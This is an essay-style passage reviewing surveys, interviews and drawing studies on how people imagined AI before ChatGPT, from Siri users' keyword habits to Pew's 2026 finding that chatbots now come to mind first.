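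Between November 2014 and February 2015, Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 people, nearly all British, who considered themselves regular users of a talking assistant, in most cases Siri. Yet 11 of them thought of it as more of a gimmick than a serious tool. They checked the weather and set reminders, usually while they were driving, cycling or looking after children. Several also used it when their hands were free, because speaking was quicker than typing, and went back to the touchscreen when it saved them no time.

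The assistant was supposed to let people talk naturally, but all 14 regular users had learned to speak to it in a special way. They dropped unnecessary words, slowed down, or changed their accents. Someone might begin with "Should I take an umbrella?" and shorten the question until it worked. Viv, a researcher in her twenties, had discovered that saying "weather" was enough, because Siri looked for keywords and ignored the other words.

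All but one of the users had started by playing with their assistant, asking for jokes and songs. The jokes gave a misleading first impression because they were the part that professional writers had polished. One woman found that Siri "nailed the jokes" but then could not follow her actual requests. Most people gave up on a task after two to six failures. Sarah, a magazine editor, said she gave Siri the benefit of the doubt and then decided it was always going to be rubbish. She also supplied the comparison with a bad PA in the paper's title.

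Among the 14 volunteers, those who knew least about technology had expected the most from their assistants. They were also the most likely to conclude, after a few failures, that the assistant could not learn, and several blamed themselves for using the wrong words. People with more technical knowledge had modest expectations and were more forgiving. Graham, a consultant, told Siri who his parents were and then asked it to remind him to ring his mother when he reached his father's house. Half of the volunteers said they didn't know what their assistant could do. Fourteen people are too few to show how common any of this was, but their accounts show how a person could use Siri for years and end up with a lower opinion of talking machines.

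Cowan and colleagues brought together 20 people from a university, most of whom seldom used Siri. Several had noticed it getting better at understanding what they said, and one remembered that the first version "hadn't the foggiest". But one woman said she still had to give it commands and make them as specific as possible. When she looked for a recipe, she would have liked Siri to ask whether she was cooking now or wanted a shopping list. Another participant thought designers should stop imitating a human assistant and make something more helpful than a person. So, with some prompting, a few infrequent users described a much better Siri.

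In *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (2019), Clark, Doyle and colleagues asked 17 people at a university what they valued in conversation, and then how this would apply to a machine. Thirteen had used a voice assistant. Their two lists were similar, but nearly every item meant something different when applied to a machine. Trust between friends meant sharing something private, while trust in a machine meant data security. A good listener was a person who cared what came next, or a machine that didn't need the request repeated. One participant compared Siri to a hammer. Another assumed that nobody could tell a chatbot how they felt and "why your morning sucked".

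The participants could imagine a machine that talked well keeping lonely people company, sorting out someone's taxes, or persuading an anxious person to go to a work event by going through the benefits. People now use chatbots for all of these. But most participants did not want one for themselves, and they described its likely uses mainly as errands. Clark and colleagues thought that experience with existing assistants had shaped these views, though they had no comparison group of people who had never used one.

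If they were right, Siri worked rather like the sketches that Smith and his colleagues showed their students. Ward's model suggests that people left Siri out of their picture of AI because the Terminator came to mind first. But Clark's participants did have assistants in mind, and they copied the exchange of one request for one answer. So thinking of Siri more readily might not have led people to imagine an open-ended conversation.

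### Whether people thought of Siri as AI

People who didn't think of Siri as AI would have had little reason to learn about AI from it. Pegasystems (2017), a company that sells AI software for customer service, surveyed 6,000 people in six countries. Only 41 per cent knew that Alexa and Google Home ran on AI, and 37 per cent knew that AI could understand speech. While 34 per cent thought they had used AI, 84 per cent used at least one product that the company counted as AI. Pegasystems had an interest in showing that people enjoy AI without realising it, and its announcement doesn't give the wording of the questions.

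Independent researchers got higher figures. *General attitudes toward AI*, published in January 2019 by GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford, reports a survey in which 493 Americans looked at ten technologies, all of which used AI, and ticked those they thought used it. Sixty-three per cent ticked virtual assistants such as Siri, about the same share as ticked social robots, and 55 per cent ticked smart speakers. Only 29 per cent ticked Google Translate, although it was probably the technology on the list most closely related to a large language model, since Google's researchers had invented the transformer for translation.

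Some of the ticks may mean little, because many people seem to have chosen whatever sounded advanced. GovAI's *Appendix B* reports that, in a separate group of respondents who saw the word "robotics" instead of "artificial intelligence", 45 per cent ticked virtual assistants.

GovAI suggests that low scores may partly reflect the "AI effect", the habit of no longer calling something AI once it is commonplace. This could explain why only 36 per cent ticked Google Search. It is a poor explanation for Siri's result, because Siri was also commonplace but came second on the list, a fraction of a point behind the robots.

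Two other large surveys are sometimes useful as a check on Pegasystems, but neither shows whether people recognised voice assistants as AI. In the autumn of 2017 Gallup asked 3,297 Americans about products that it had already classed as AI, and found that 47 per cent used an assistant on their phone and 22 per cent used one at home. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 Americans in December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Asked which of four customer service features used AI, 65 per cent correctly picked the chatbot, but it was easy to guess because the other options were a feedback survey, a contact form and a page of frequently asked questions. Pew did not ask about voice assistants.

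Probably between two-fifths and two-thirds of people would have agreed, if asked, that Alexa used AI. That share is too large for the simple explanation that the public had no idea. But it is easier to recognise Siri on a list than to think of it unprompted, and easier still to agree that it uses AI without expecting AI in general to resemble it, so someone who timed eggs with his phone might have ticked the box and still drawn AI as a silver humanoid.

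### The argument from Siri

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had worked on the dangers of AI for more than five years when he wrote in 2023 about how the latest models had surprised him. He thinks that he, at least, should have known better. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him had never imagined that if AIs got smart enough, people could simply talk to them and be understood. He had spoken to Siri, but "Obviously, that didn't count". Then he talked aloud to a somewhat cleverer program with a human-sounding voice, and it felt like being on the phone.

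When he tried to recall what he had pictured before, he found little more than something like a brain in a box, with laptops. He knew about HAL and robots, but he felt that the real future could not resemble science fiction, so he dismissed everything that did and put nothing in its place. "What was so hard about imagining Siri, but smarter?" he asked. His account adds a cause of blank expectations to those psychologists have suggested. People who know the Terminator is a bad guide may grow so wary of fictional pictures that they reject the good ones too.

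His question implies an argument, which goes roughly as follows.

1. From 2011 on, a large part of the public had a machine that took spoken requests and answered in a human voice.
2. Many of these people expected AI to become about as capable as a person.
3. A machine that capable would understand what people said to it.
4. If people can get what they want from a machine by asking, most of them will ask, and companies will sell them machines to ask.
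5. People should therefore have expected advanced AI to reach them as something they could talk with, probably on a device they already owned.

The surveys show that people had the machine, though it took keywords more readily than sentences. There is also decent evidence that they expected capable AI. The median respondent in GovAI's survey gave a 54 per cent chance that, within ten years, machines would be able to do nearly all economically important tasks better than a typical person. Many may have answered without much thought, but it is hard to read that answer as a belief that AI would stay limited to simple tasks such as setting timers.

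A machine that could do human work would almost by definition understand speech, because much of that work consists of understanding what someone wants. Bostrom had called open-ended question answering "AI-complete" for much the same reason. Anyone who had seen HAL in *2001* could have concluded this without Siri. Siri showed that a company would give a talking machine to everybody and that people would use it for trivial requests. People only had to imagine a machine with HAL's abilities being used the way Siri was.

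Experience with Siri counted against the claim that people would want to ask a machine questions. Siri's users had learned that talking to a machine on a bus was embarrassing and that they would have to go back to typing when a request failed. BuzzFeed News' *Google, Amazon, And Apple Don’t Want You To Fear AI Anymore* (2018) cites a Pew survey in which 61 per cent of people without a voice assistant said they were not interested. But these people were judging an assistant that did little. Someone who finds it tiresome to shout "weather" at a phone may be delighted to ask it why her landlord's letter sounds threatening. A person reasoning from Siri in 2015 would probably have been right to expect conversation with computers, but wrong to expect it to begin with speech. The first product to succeed was a text box, and good spoken conversation came later.

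Critics of this argument can point to a decade of slow progress in conversation. Someone who tried Siri in 2012 and again in 2020 would have found that it recognised speech much better but conversed about as badly, and could reasonably have concluded that conversation was the hard part. In the same years, programs learned to recognise photographs and beat the world's best Go players, and self-driving cars took to the roads. A sensible observer might therefore have expected machines to see and drive well long before they could talk well. This is a good reason for having got the order wrong, but a weaker one for leaving conversation out of one's picture of advanced AI altogether, since slow progress mostly suggests a late arrival.

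The technical gap between Siri and a language model is just as real, and an engineer who knew how Siri worked had good reason to think it wouldn't lead to anything more advanced. But this excuses the engineer more than anyone else. The people Luger and Sellen interviewed didn't know about slots, and half didn't even know what Siri could do. People can also foresee what form a technology will take without knowing how it will work or when it will arrive. Apple's film-makers in 1987 knew nothing of language models, and neither did Jonze, who imagined Samantha after twenty seconds with a bad chatbot.

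Their example is also evidence against a strong version of the argument. If people could imagine conversational AI in 1987 and in the early 2000s, and if hundreds of millions of people then used Siri without imagining such AI, then Siri was neither necessary nor sufficient for imagining it.

Carlsmith offers a way to check whether someone's surprise was avoidable. A consistent person's present estimate of a probability should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by likelihood. Suppose a woman in 2015 gives a 10 per cent chance that most people will one day discuss anything they like with a computer, and a chance *q* that she will see a demonstration that raises her estimate to 50 per cent. Her estimate in every other case can't be below zero, so the average is at least *q* × 50 per cent, and *q* can't be more than 20 per cent. If she thinks such a demonstration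 is likelier than that, her 10 per cent is already too low. In general, nobody should put the chance of a *k*-fold rise in their own estimate above 1/*k*.

Carlsmith applies this to the fear of AI, but it fits Siri well. If asked in 2015 whether a really intelligent phone would be able to hold a conversation, many people would presumably have said "Of course", so they already believed what later amazed them. Carlsmith calls the skill of spotting such beliefs in time "noticing your non-confusion", a phrase he takes from his friend Trevor Levin. But the rule can't help people who have never thought of the question, and most people probably hadn't.

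### Hindsight

People also tend to say "of course" about anything that has already happened. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 using a war his students knew nothing about, fought between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The students all read the same short account and then estimated how probable four outcomes had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

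Fischhoff's students who were not told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. Students told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those not told the outcome. Students found more support in the same account for whichever outcome they were given. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but they could not.

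Anyone looking back at Siri now knows the outcome, like the students who knew who had won. In 2016 the evidence pointed in several directions. Driverless cars were on the roads, companies were promising friendly robots for the kitchen, and Facebook was testing M, an assistant that passed difficult requests to human workers. If a household robot had arrived first, people would be asking how anyone with a robot vacuum cleaner could have failed to predict it. Carlsmith's "oh, duh" dates from after GPT-4, so it is weak evidence of what he could have worked out in 2015.

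What people wrote before they knew the outcome can't be explained by hindsight, and it shows that some researchers and companies did expect conversation. Luger and Sellen wrote in 2016 that there was every reason to believe spoken dialogue would become the way into many important services. Amazon was then preparing a million-dollar prize for a university team whose program could chat sensibly for 20 minutes about the news or popular culture. Nobody had won it when BuzzFeed News covered the contest in May 2018. That same week Google demonstrated Duplex, which phoned a restaurant to book a table and said "um" in the right places, and people called it mind-blowing and terrifying.

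These people worked on assistants or wrote about them, so they had reason to consider where the products were heading. For everyone else, Siri was weaker evidence of what advanced AI would be like than it now seems. A thoughtful user in 2016 should have thought advanced AI at least as likely to be a clever version of Siri as a humanoid robot, but had no good reason to be sure of it or to expect it within six years.

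Some people imagined what talking computers might become and laughed at the idea. In March 2018, two Google engineers published a blog post about making synthetic voices more expressive. BuzzFeed News quotes a reader who asked what the point was, and whether computers would soon be writing people's books or keeping them company with hours of talk about life and love.

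## What the public pictured before ChatGPT, 2018 to 2022

Most people in Britain would have found a computer that talked for hours about life and love just as odd. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed 1,078 members of an online panel and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. They asked everyone who had heard of AI about eight claims about the future, including that AI might become a perfect friend, always willing to listen and able to satisfy every wish. Only 16 per cent had come across this idea in the media or in conversation. On a ten-point scale, 18 per cent rated it likely to come true, 26 per cent rated it unlikely, and the rest were in between. The idea worried 30 per cent and excited 11 per cent.

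The survey in *Scary Robots* probably took place in 2018, about four years before ChatGPT. The paper doesn't give the date, but its reference list includes web pages the researchers consulted in November 2018 and January 2019.

Far more people, 44 per cent, had heard that computers might become more powerful than us, and 30 per cent thought this likely. So the British public knew stories about machines rebelling much better than stories about machines that listen. But Cave and colleagues acknowledge that the claim about friendship was extreme. Someone could doubt that software would ever meet their every desire and still expect to chat with it.

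Another of the eight claims, that AI might make daily life easier "because we could ask computers to do more tasks for us", came closer to how people now use AI. Fifty-three per cent had heard this, 48 per cent thought it likely and only 5 per cent thought it unlikely. In every age group, more than half expected it to affect them personally in their lifetime. These figures don't show that half the country foresaw ChatGPT, because the researchers wrote the sentence and "ask" can mean many things. One person may have thought of Siri, another of a robot taking orders, and a third only of having less to do.

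### Describing AI to a friend

Before showing people these claims, Cave and colleagues asked whether they had heard of artificial intelligence. Eighty-five per cent had, 11 per cent had not, and 4 per cent didn't know. The researchers then asked those who had heard of it how they would describe AI to a friend. They could answer in their own words or skip the question, and they had not yet seen a definition.

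Of the 622 people who answered, 42 per cent described AI in a way the researchers considered plausible, as computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions. Robots appeared in 156 answers (25 per cent). Some people described their feelings instead, and 36 wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy".

According to the paper's summary, 25 per cent "thought it meant robots", but this claim is stronger than the count can support. The count includes everyone who mentioned robots, and some of them might have done so just to give an example. The question was also about what AI is, so the answers aren't forecasts. In 2018 a factory robot that could recognise parts was a good example of AI, and someone who named it might have expected future AI to take some other form. The researchers thought the confusion understandable, because robotics and AI overlap and films often give AI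 a body.

The survey also gives a rough measure of how many people had heard of AI but had no picture of it, although that was not its purpose. About 916 of the 1,078 respondents (85 per cent) had heard of AI. If 622 of them described it, about 294 did not, which is nearly a third of those who knew the term and almost twice the number who mentioned robots. The estimate is approximate because the 85 per cent is weighted and the 622 is a plain count.

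Some of the 294 presumably had no idea what to write. Others may have had a clear picture of AI, in a few cases a humanoid robot, but not wanted to type out a definition in a long questionnaire for a market research panel. This makes the robot figure uncertain too. Among people who had heard of AI, the share was 17 per cent if none of the 294 would have mentioned robots and 49 per cent if all of them would have. Both extremes are unlikely, but the true share can't be determined from the survey.

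Conversely, a person can define AI correctly and still have no picture of it. "Computers that can think for themselves" would count as a plausible answer, but it doesn't show whether the writer expected to type to such a computer, speak to it, or never come across one. The commuter who could say only "computers, I suppose" had nearly given a passing answer. So the number of people who skipped the question probably includes many who had a picture of AI and leaves out many who didn't. To count the people who had no picture, researchers would have to ask what people expected to see or do when they used an advanced AI, and record "no idea" as an answer.

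The proportion who leave such a question blank also varies a great deal. *Allied Health Professionals’ Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in the Clinical Setting* reports how health workers defined AI. While 210 gave an answer, 21 left the space blank or said they did not know, so about 9 per cent gave no definition. Robots accounted for 4 per cent of the definitions, and one person wrote "an online personality", which describes a chatbot fairly well. The comparison with the British survey is loose, because these were professionals answering questions about AI in their own work, perhaps some years later. It does suggest that the 294 reflect the panel and the questionnaire as well as what people had in mind.

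### Drawing an AI colleague

Drawings avoid some of these difficulties, since it is hard to draw a definition. On 31 August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers at the University of Würzburg in Germany collected drawings from 174 employees in the United Kingdom for *How do employees imagine AI they want to work with* (Straka, Koch and colleagues, 2023). Participants imagined working with AI, used a computer mouse to draw an AI they would like to work with, and then chose five adjectives for it. Three of the researchers together sorted the drawings by what they appeared to show.

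| Group | Drawings | What people drew |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 65 | 21 detailed faces, 19 whole bodies, 12 smileys, 9 upper bodies and 4 faces in a box |
| Robot | 50 | Robot faces, or whole robots with arms or legs |
| Simple shape | 20 | Circles, rectangles, boxes, triangles and swirls |
| Hardware | 18 | Often desktop computers, laptops or smart speakers |
| Computer science | 11 | Networks, logic gates, or zeros and ones |
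| Animal | 8 | Four-legged creatures, or figures with features such as a tail or whiskers |
| Other | 3 | A plant, some on-screen buttons and a floating cube |

These numbers add up to 175, one more than the number of drawings. Somebody may have miscounted or put one drawing in two groups. Either way, humans and robots make up about two-thirds of the drawings.

Nobody drew a smartphone. Straka and colleagues found this surprising, because people use their phones every day and phones use AI for many things. They had even picked a phone as one of three typical forms of AI for participants to rate after drawing. But the result fits an Australian survey from 2020 that they cite, in which many people first thought of robots, computers and humans, and Ward's path-of-least-resistance model, in which people start from whatever comes to mind most readily. In GovAI's survey, Americans had recognised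 virtual assistants as AI about as often as robots, but they were shown a list, while the employees in the drawing study started with a blank page.

The three researchers recognised no phones among the drawings, but some people may still have drawn them. The researchers sorted the drawings without reading the adjectives, and a phone drawn with a computer mouse looks much like a rectangle, which they would have put with the simple shapes. At least one smart speaker may have ended up there too, because the adjectives people gave for their simple shapes included two references to Alexa or Amazon.

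Of the 65 drawings of humans, 37 showed only a face. A smiley without a body suggests a friendly program more than a robot, and a face in a box could easily be a face on a screen. Straka's group also divided the robot drawings into faces and whole bodies, but didn't report how many there were of each. The study is therefore good evidence that these employees gave AI humanlike features, but weaker evidence that they expected it to have a body.

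If one of the 174 had known what was coming in November, she might have drawn a laptop with a box for typing, which the researchers would have classified as hardware. If she thought the conversation mattered more than the machine, she might have drawn a smiling face with a speech bubble, which they would probably have classified as human. Sorting drawings by appearance can't distinguish her from a colleague who wanted a mechanical secretary, because the main novelty of ChatGPT was what people could do with it.

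People supplied 354 adjectives for the human drawings. Of these, 134 were words such as "friendly" and "kind", while only 22 were words such as "intelligent". For the drawings of networks and logic gates, just two of the 67 adjectives were about warmth. People who call a colleague friendly and approachable usually expect to talk to them, so many of these employees may have imagined some kind of conversation. However, the researchers didn't ask about this, and a robot can also be friendly without talking.

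The drawings were friendly partly because participants were asked to draw an AI they would like to work with. All but eight of the human drawings were smiling. The British survey had asked what AI was, and some people had answered "creepy". The same person could have given both responses without contradiction, since one is about AI in general and the other is about a colleague they could design. Nobody in either study was predicting what AI would look like when it arrived.

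### How the wording changes the picture

In an earlier experiment, two of the Würzburg researchers had explicitly told people to imagine a body for a smart speaker. Carolus and Wienrich (2022), in *Imagine this smart speaker to have a body*, gave each of 60 people, nearly all students, an Amazon Echo Dot or a Google Home Mini that they could look at and touch but not talk to. Participants had half an hour to draw the body they imagined for it. Thirty-two drew a human being, 13 drew a robot, and the other 15 drew animals, objects, abstract designs or the speaker as it was.

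Because the instructions asked for a body, the experiment can't show that people normally picture one when they talk to Alexa. It is more useful for showing what kind of body the students chose. They rated 16 of their 25 Echos as female and 13 of their 27 Google Homes as having no particular gender. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but the obvious explanation is that Amazon gave its assistant a woman's name, while Google called its assistant the Google Assistant. Most of these students had hardly used either product, so they may have imagined a whole person from just a name and perhaps an advertisement. Carolus and Wienrich say that drawings are a weak way to diagnose what is in someone's mind, and they treat them as a starting point for discussion.

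In *There's a creepy guy on the other end at Google!*, researchers asked middle-school pupils to draw Google, and people were the main subject of 10 of the 26 drawings. One pupil drew a man and a woman in glasses, "smart people who know a lot of information", whom Google had hired for their knowledge. Another drew scientists answering scientific questions. These pupils were wrong about how a search engine works, but they had imagined something rather like a later chatbot, with a clever human answering whatever you ask. A researcher who looked only at the figures in the drawings would have missed this and might have concluded that children think Google has a body.

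People's drawings of "artificial intelligence" vary more when they get less guidance. In 2017 Elizabeth Phillips and three colleagues published studies in which people drew a household robot, a military robot, a humanoid robot, a robot of no particular kind, or an AI. *MetaMorph* (2025), a paper on classifying robot shapes, reports that they analysed 155 robot drawings. According to Straka and colleagues, household robots looked more human, while military robots and AI had fewer facial features. The drawings of AI ranged from humanoids to abstract networks. The AI prompt was probably the fairest of the drawing tasks, because it neither asked for a colleague nor mentioned a body. Its results give the least support to the idea that nearly everyone thought of AI as a robot.

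Some people could also start from a voice assistant and imagine something much better. *Conversational Assistants and Gender Stereotypes* (Cercas Curry, Robertson and Rieser, 2020) describes a public workshop where participants drew Alexa as they imagined it, and then their ideal assistant. One drawing showed Alexa as a glamorous woman in an evening dress, "people pleasing, inoffensive", and another showed it as a black box, a humourless entity that collected data. One ideal assistant was a piece of octopus-shaped jewellery, which its designer wanted to be funny, empathise, give advice and be completely trustworthy. Many people now hope for similar qualities in a chatbot.

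The researchers chose these examples for their variety, so the examples don't show how common such ideas were. People who sign up for a workshop on voice assistants have also thought about them more than most. But the designer of the octopus took an assistant that set timers and asked what a good one would be like, which is what people could have done according to the argument from Siri.

The best evidence that wording matters comes from a study that gave the same children two different drawing prompts. In *Have You Ever Seen a Robot?*, Giang, Addimando and colleagues (2023) collected drawings from just over 100 children aged 7 to 12 in Italian-speaking Switzerland, during a school project that ran from 2018 to 2020. The children first drew whatever came to mind when they thought of a robot, then drew a real robot they had seen.

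For the first question, 74 per cent of the children drew a humanoid. For the second, 7 per cent drew a humanoid, 57 per cent drew something else, most often a machine on wheels, and 36 per cent drew nothing. Many of the children therefore had two ideas of a robot, one from the stock picture and one from experience, and the question determined which one they drew. Someone who draws AI as a silver humanoid but uses a phone's voice assistant to set timers may also have two separate ideas of AI.

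The study has weaknesses. All the children answered the questions in the same order, so a child who had just drawn a humanoid may have thought the second drawing was supposed to be different. Real humanoid robots are also rare, so children who draw what they have seen would probably draw few of them. The 36 per cent who drew nothing probably include some who had a robot vacuum cleaner at home but didn't think of it as a robot. Their missing drawings, like the descriptions of AI that some adults left blank, are hard to interpret without knowing why the children and adults gave no answer.

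In the Swiss study, many of the machine-like drawings for the first question showed Thymio, a small wheeled robot that some of the schools had already used in lessons. The younger children drew most of them, and Giang and colleagues suggest that more of the younger children had used Thymio in class. If so, a real example had replaced the stock picture for these children, even though they had seen plenty of cartoons. A voice assistant such as Siri should have been able to do the same for adults, but people can use Siri for years without needing to think of it as artificial intelligence, whereas children who use Thymio in a robotics lesson are told that it is a robot.

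Talking about robots may have a similar effect. In *Investigating Mental Representations about Robots in Preschool Children*, Monaco, Ceol and colleagues (2018) studied Italian children aged three to six. About 64 per cent of the children's first drawings of a robot were human-like. After a conversation with a teacher, who also showed them five pictures of robots, the figure fell to about 54 per cent. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the pictures may have had more effect than the conversation. Each child also drew a self-portrait, so the researchers could check whether a robot with a round head and stick arms simply reflected how that child drew people.

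### How much came from films

Only 14 of the 622 people who described AI in the British survey, about 2 per cent, mentioned fiction. Every work they named was a film or television series. Six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I.*, whose title contains the term they were asked to define. Two each named *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*, and one each named *I, Robot* and *Star Wars*. Films had come up far more often in Yudkowsky's conversations, but he was usually talking about whether AI would be dangerous, and a warning about dangerous machines is much more likely to remind someone of the Terminator than a request for a definition is.

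Films may have had more influence than the low figure suggests, because the researchers hadn't asked where people got their ideas, and someone describing AI to a friend has no reason to give a source. People are also bad at keeping track of where their ideas come from, as Marsh's experiments had shown. A man who wrote "robots" might have been thinking of C-3PO without realising it, or of a news report about a car factory. Cave and colleagues consider the sample too small to support any conclusion about fiction and recommend further research.

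Straka and colleagues in Würzburg were less careful. They write that ideas about AI "seem to be strongly dominated by pop cultural influences", but they didn't ask the 174 employees in their study what films they had seen or what had given them the idea for their drawing. The second question would have needed only one more box on the form. Ward's group asked it in 2002, when students drew aliens, and only a minority of the answers mentioned anything other than Earth animals.

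Differences between groups in the British survey offer some indirect evidence, but it is mixed. Forty-eight per cent of men had heard that computers might become more powerful than us, compared with 39 per cent of women. Cave and colleagues suggest that this could be because science fiction was long aimed at boys. But people with less education and lower-paid jobs were also less likely to have heard the idea, at 39 per cent compared with 47 per cent for everyone else. This surprised the researchers, because tabloid newspapers often illustrate harmless stories about AI with a picture of the Terminator. If those pictures had strongly shaped people's ideas, we would expect tabloid readers to be the most likely to have heard the idea.

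The Swiss children seem to have drawn robots in general rather than particular ones. For each drawing, the researchers recorded whether they could recognise a specific robot, real or fictional. The two most common types, which together made up 46 per cent of the children's first drawings, were humanoids with limbs and a face that the researchers could not match to any robot they knew. The researchers did call some groups of drawings Wall-E, Eve and HAL, but they chose these names for convenience, and the HAL group contains vacuum cleaners and factory arms. The children could have picked up their general picture of a robot from films, toys or classmates.

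## What changed once machines could converse, 2022 to 2026

ChatGPT gave adults an example of AI at least as noticeable as the wheeled robot some of the Swiss children knew from school. In November 2022, most people knew of machines that could really converse only from stories, but by February 2026 about half of American adults were using one. If people base their picture of AI on the first example that comes to mind, as Ward's experiments suggest, that picture should have changed.

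### Surprise at OpenAI

The people who built ChatGPT did not expect much of it. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 as a "low-key research preview", so quietly that many employees didn't notice. According to an account that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, some who did notice bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Five days after the release, OpenAI's president reported that it had a million users.

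The developers were still getting used to ChatGPT's popularity when MIT Technology Review interviewed them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023). Jan Leike called the response overwhelming. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, had expected people to find the program intuitive and had expected it to gain a following, but not to become so popular with the general public. Sandhini Agarwal said the number of users had surprised all of them.

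The OpenAI team was surprised because they had misjudged how much other people would want their chatbot. A mistaken picture of AI can't explain the surprise, since they already had the working program in front of them. TechYes (2024) describes the doubts within the team, who saw chatbots as a minor, unremarkable area of machine learning with no successful precedents. Facebook's parent company had just withdrawn Galactica, a language model that made up research. The team's own program had obvious limitations, and they discussed turning it into a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding. Schulman argued for keeping it broad, while others wanted to wait for GPT-4, the more capable model that OpenAI was already developing.

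If the team had chosen the meetings tool, the public would have got something like one of Drexler's specialised services, and might have gone on thinking of AI much as before. The phrase "no successful precedents" suggests that the team, like Carlsmith, did not count Siri or Alexa, though hundreds of millions of people had used them by then. Like the users who gave up on Siri after a few failures, the team seems to have concluded from the weakness of earlier chatbots that people had little use for conversation with a machine.

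People recalled this after the product had succeeded, and founders of successful products like to say that nobody believed in them. The bets are better evidence because people made them before they knew the result, but the story of the bets comes from a single employee.

### The voice from *Her*

OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice in 2023, but the program worked in stages, rather like the old Siri. One model turned the user's speech into text, the language model wrote a reply, and a third model read it out. Each stage took time, and the language model received only the words, without the speaker's tone. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a single model that could take in and produce sound and reply about as quickly as a person.

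Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted one word on the social network X that day, "her". Most people, including Creative Bloq in *'AI from the movies' is becoming a reality*, took it as a reference to the film in which a man falls in love with his operating system. Altman wrote in a blog post about the release, *GPT-4o*, that the new voice "feels like AI from the movies", that he was still a bit surprised it was real, and that talking to a computer had never felt natural to him before. One of the model's developers, jbetker (2024), wrote in his own piece, also titled *GPT-4o*, that he thought it was the first program people would rather speak to than type to. People who had tried it kept telling him that watching the demonstration was not enough.

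Both men were promoting a product, and the comparison with a popular film was good publicity until it drew criticism. Laptop Mag's *Sam Altman's GPT-4o joke is perfect for all the wrong reasons* appeared the day after the demonstration. Within a week Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced the operating system in *Her*, said that she had refused OpenAI's request to voice ChatGPT, and that one of the voices in the demonstration sounded eerily like her own. OpenAI denied imitating her but withdrew the voice. If her account is right, the film influenced what OpenAI wanted to build as well as what people compared ChatGPT with.

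Altman also wrote in his post that OpenAI's founders had expected to create AI and then use it themselves to produce all sorts of benefits for the world. By 2024 it looked to him as though OpenAI would create AI and other people would use it. When the company started in 2015, people who worried about advanced AI usually pictured a brain in a box, with makers but no customers. OpenAI's founders were more hopeful about advanced AI, but they hadn't pictured ordinary users either, such as a pupil working on fractions.

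### Siri, but smarter

Siri was the obvious product to become the voice in *Her*, since it already had a voice and a place on people's phones, but this took until September 2026. According to MacRumors' *Siri in iOS 27* (2026), Apple introduced a smarter version in 2024, a month after OpenAI's demonstration, then had to delay it because the underlying design was not good enough. MacRumors' *5+ Things to Know About the Siri Chatbot Coming in iOS 27* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Siri could answer common questions and do simple tasks but still could not hold a conversation. Apple had not originally planned to make a full chatbot, but changed its mind because other companies' chatbots had become too popular to ignore.

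Apple unveiled the new version, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026. It is based on Google's Gemini models, under an agreement the two companies announced in January (News Anyway, *Siri AI iOS 27 Arrives with Gemini-Powered Upgrade*, 2026). The public received it in mid-September with iOS 27, that year's iPhone software (Christoffel, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, 2026). People can now talk with Siri at length, type to it in an app that keeps their past conversations, and make several requests in one sentence. *Siri AI in iOS 27* (MacRumors) gives examples such as finding a lease that a landlord emailed last month and writing a quick reply to an email. Some old faults remained that summer, when a tester of the first trial version found that it misheard some non-American accents and would not answer questions about his exercise, although it had access to the records.

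Carlsmith's "Siri, but smarter" now exists, on the same phones and under the same name. Apple built it by adopting another company's language models rather than extending the old list of commands, after ChatGPT had shown that people wanted to converse with a machine. A 2011 prediction that Siri would one day discuss anything would have taken 15 years to come true, and by then people could already have such conversations with ChatGPT by typing into a text box.

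### What comes to mind first

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey that used a method close to Ward's for measuring which examples are most accessible. Between 17 and 23 February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 American adults for "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind". People answered in a few words of their own, which the researchers then sorted. This question comes before those that name ChatGPT in Pew's published results, so the survey itself probably did not prompt people to think of chatbots.

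| First type of AI that came to mind | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Chatbots, in general or by brand | 29% |
| Robots and science fiction | 8% |
| Images and videos | 7% |
| Generative AI and large language models | 6% |
| Search engines | 3% |
| Virtual assistants | 2% |
| AI agents | under 0.5% |
| Driverless cars | under 0.5% |
| No answer | 8% |

The remaining answers covered topics such as social media, medicine and scams, or were complaints about AI, and Pew put 16 per cent under "other". Chatbots had a clear lead over robots, which would have reached only 16 per cent even if everyone who gave no answer had been thinking of one. People who mentioned films still named some of the familiar ones, including *The Terminator* and *2001*.

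Only 2 per cent named a virtual assistant, the category that would cover Siri and Alexa, although 35 per cent of the same adults said they had a smart speaker. This suggests that people can own a talking machine for years without thinking of it as their main example of AI. The evidence is imperfect because chatbots may have replaced assistants as the first example people thought of by 2026, and nobody asked the same question in 2016, when assistants had less competition.

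People who use chatbots don't always think of them first. Forty-nine per cent of adults said they used one, so at least a fifth of all adults used one but named something else. Some of them presumably gave answers that mean much the same thing, such as "generative AI".

These figures can't be set against the British survey's to measure change over time. About 25 per cent of the people who described AI in that survey mentioned robots, compared with 8 per cent in Pew's, but the British figure leaves out everyone who skipped the question or had never heard of AI, while Pew's covers all adults. As a share of the whole British panel, about 14 per cent mentioned robots. The questions also differed. A person explaining AI to a friend may mention robots as one example among several, and the researchers counted every such mention, whereas Pew asked for only the first type that came to mind. There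 were also few famous AI products to name in 2018, and the two groups lived in different countries. Robots have very likely become less prominent in people's ideas of AI since ChatGPT, but these two surveys can't show by how much.

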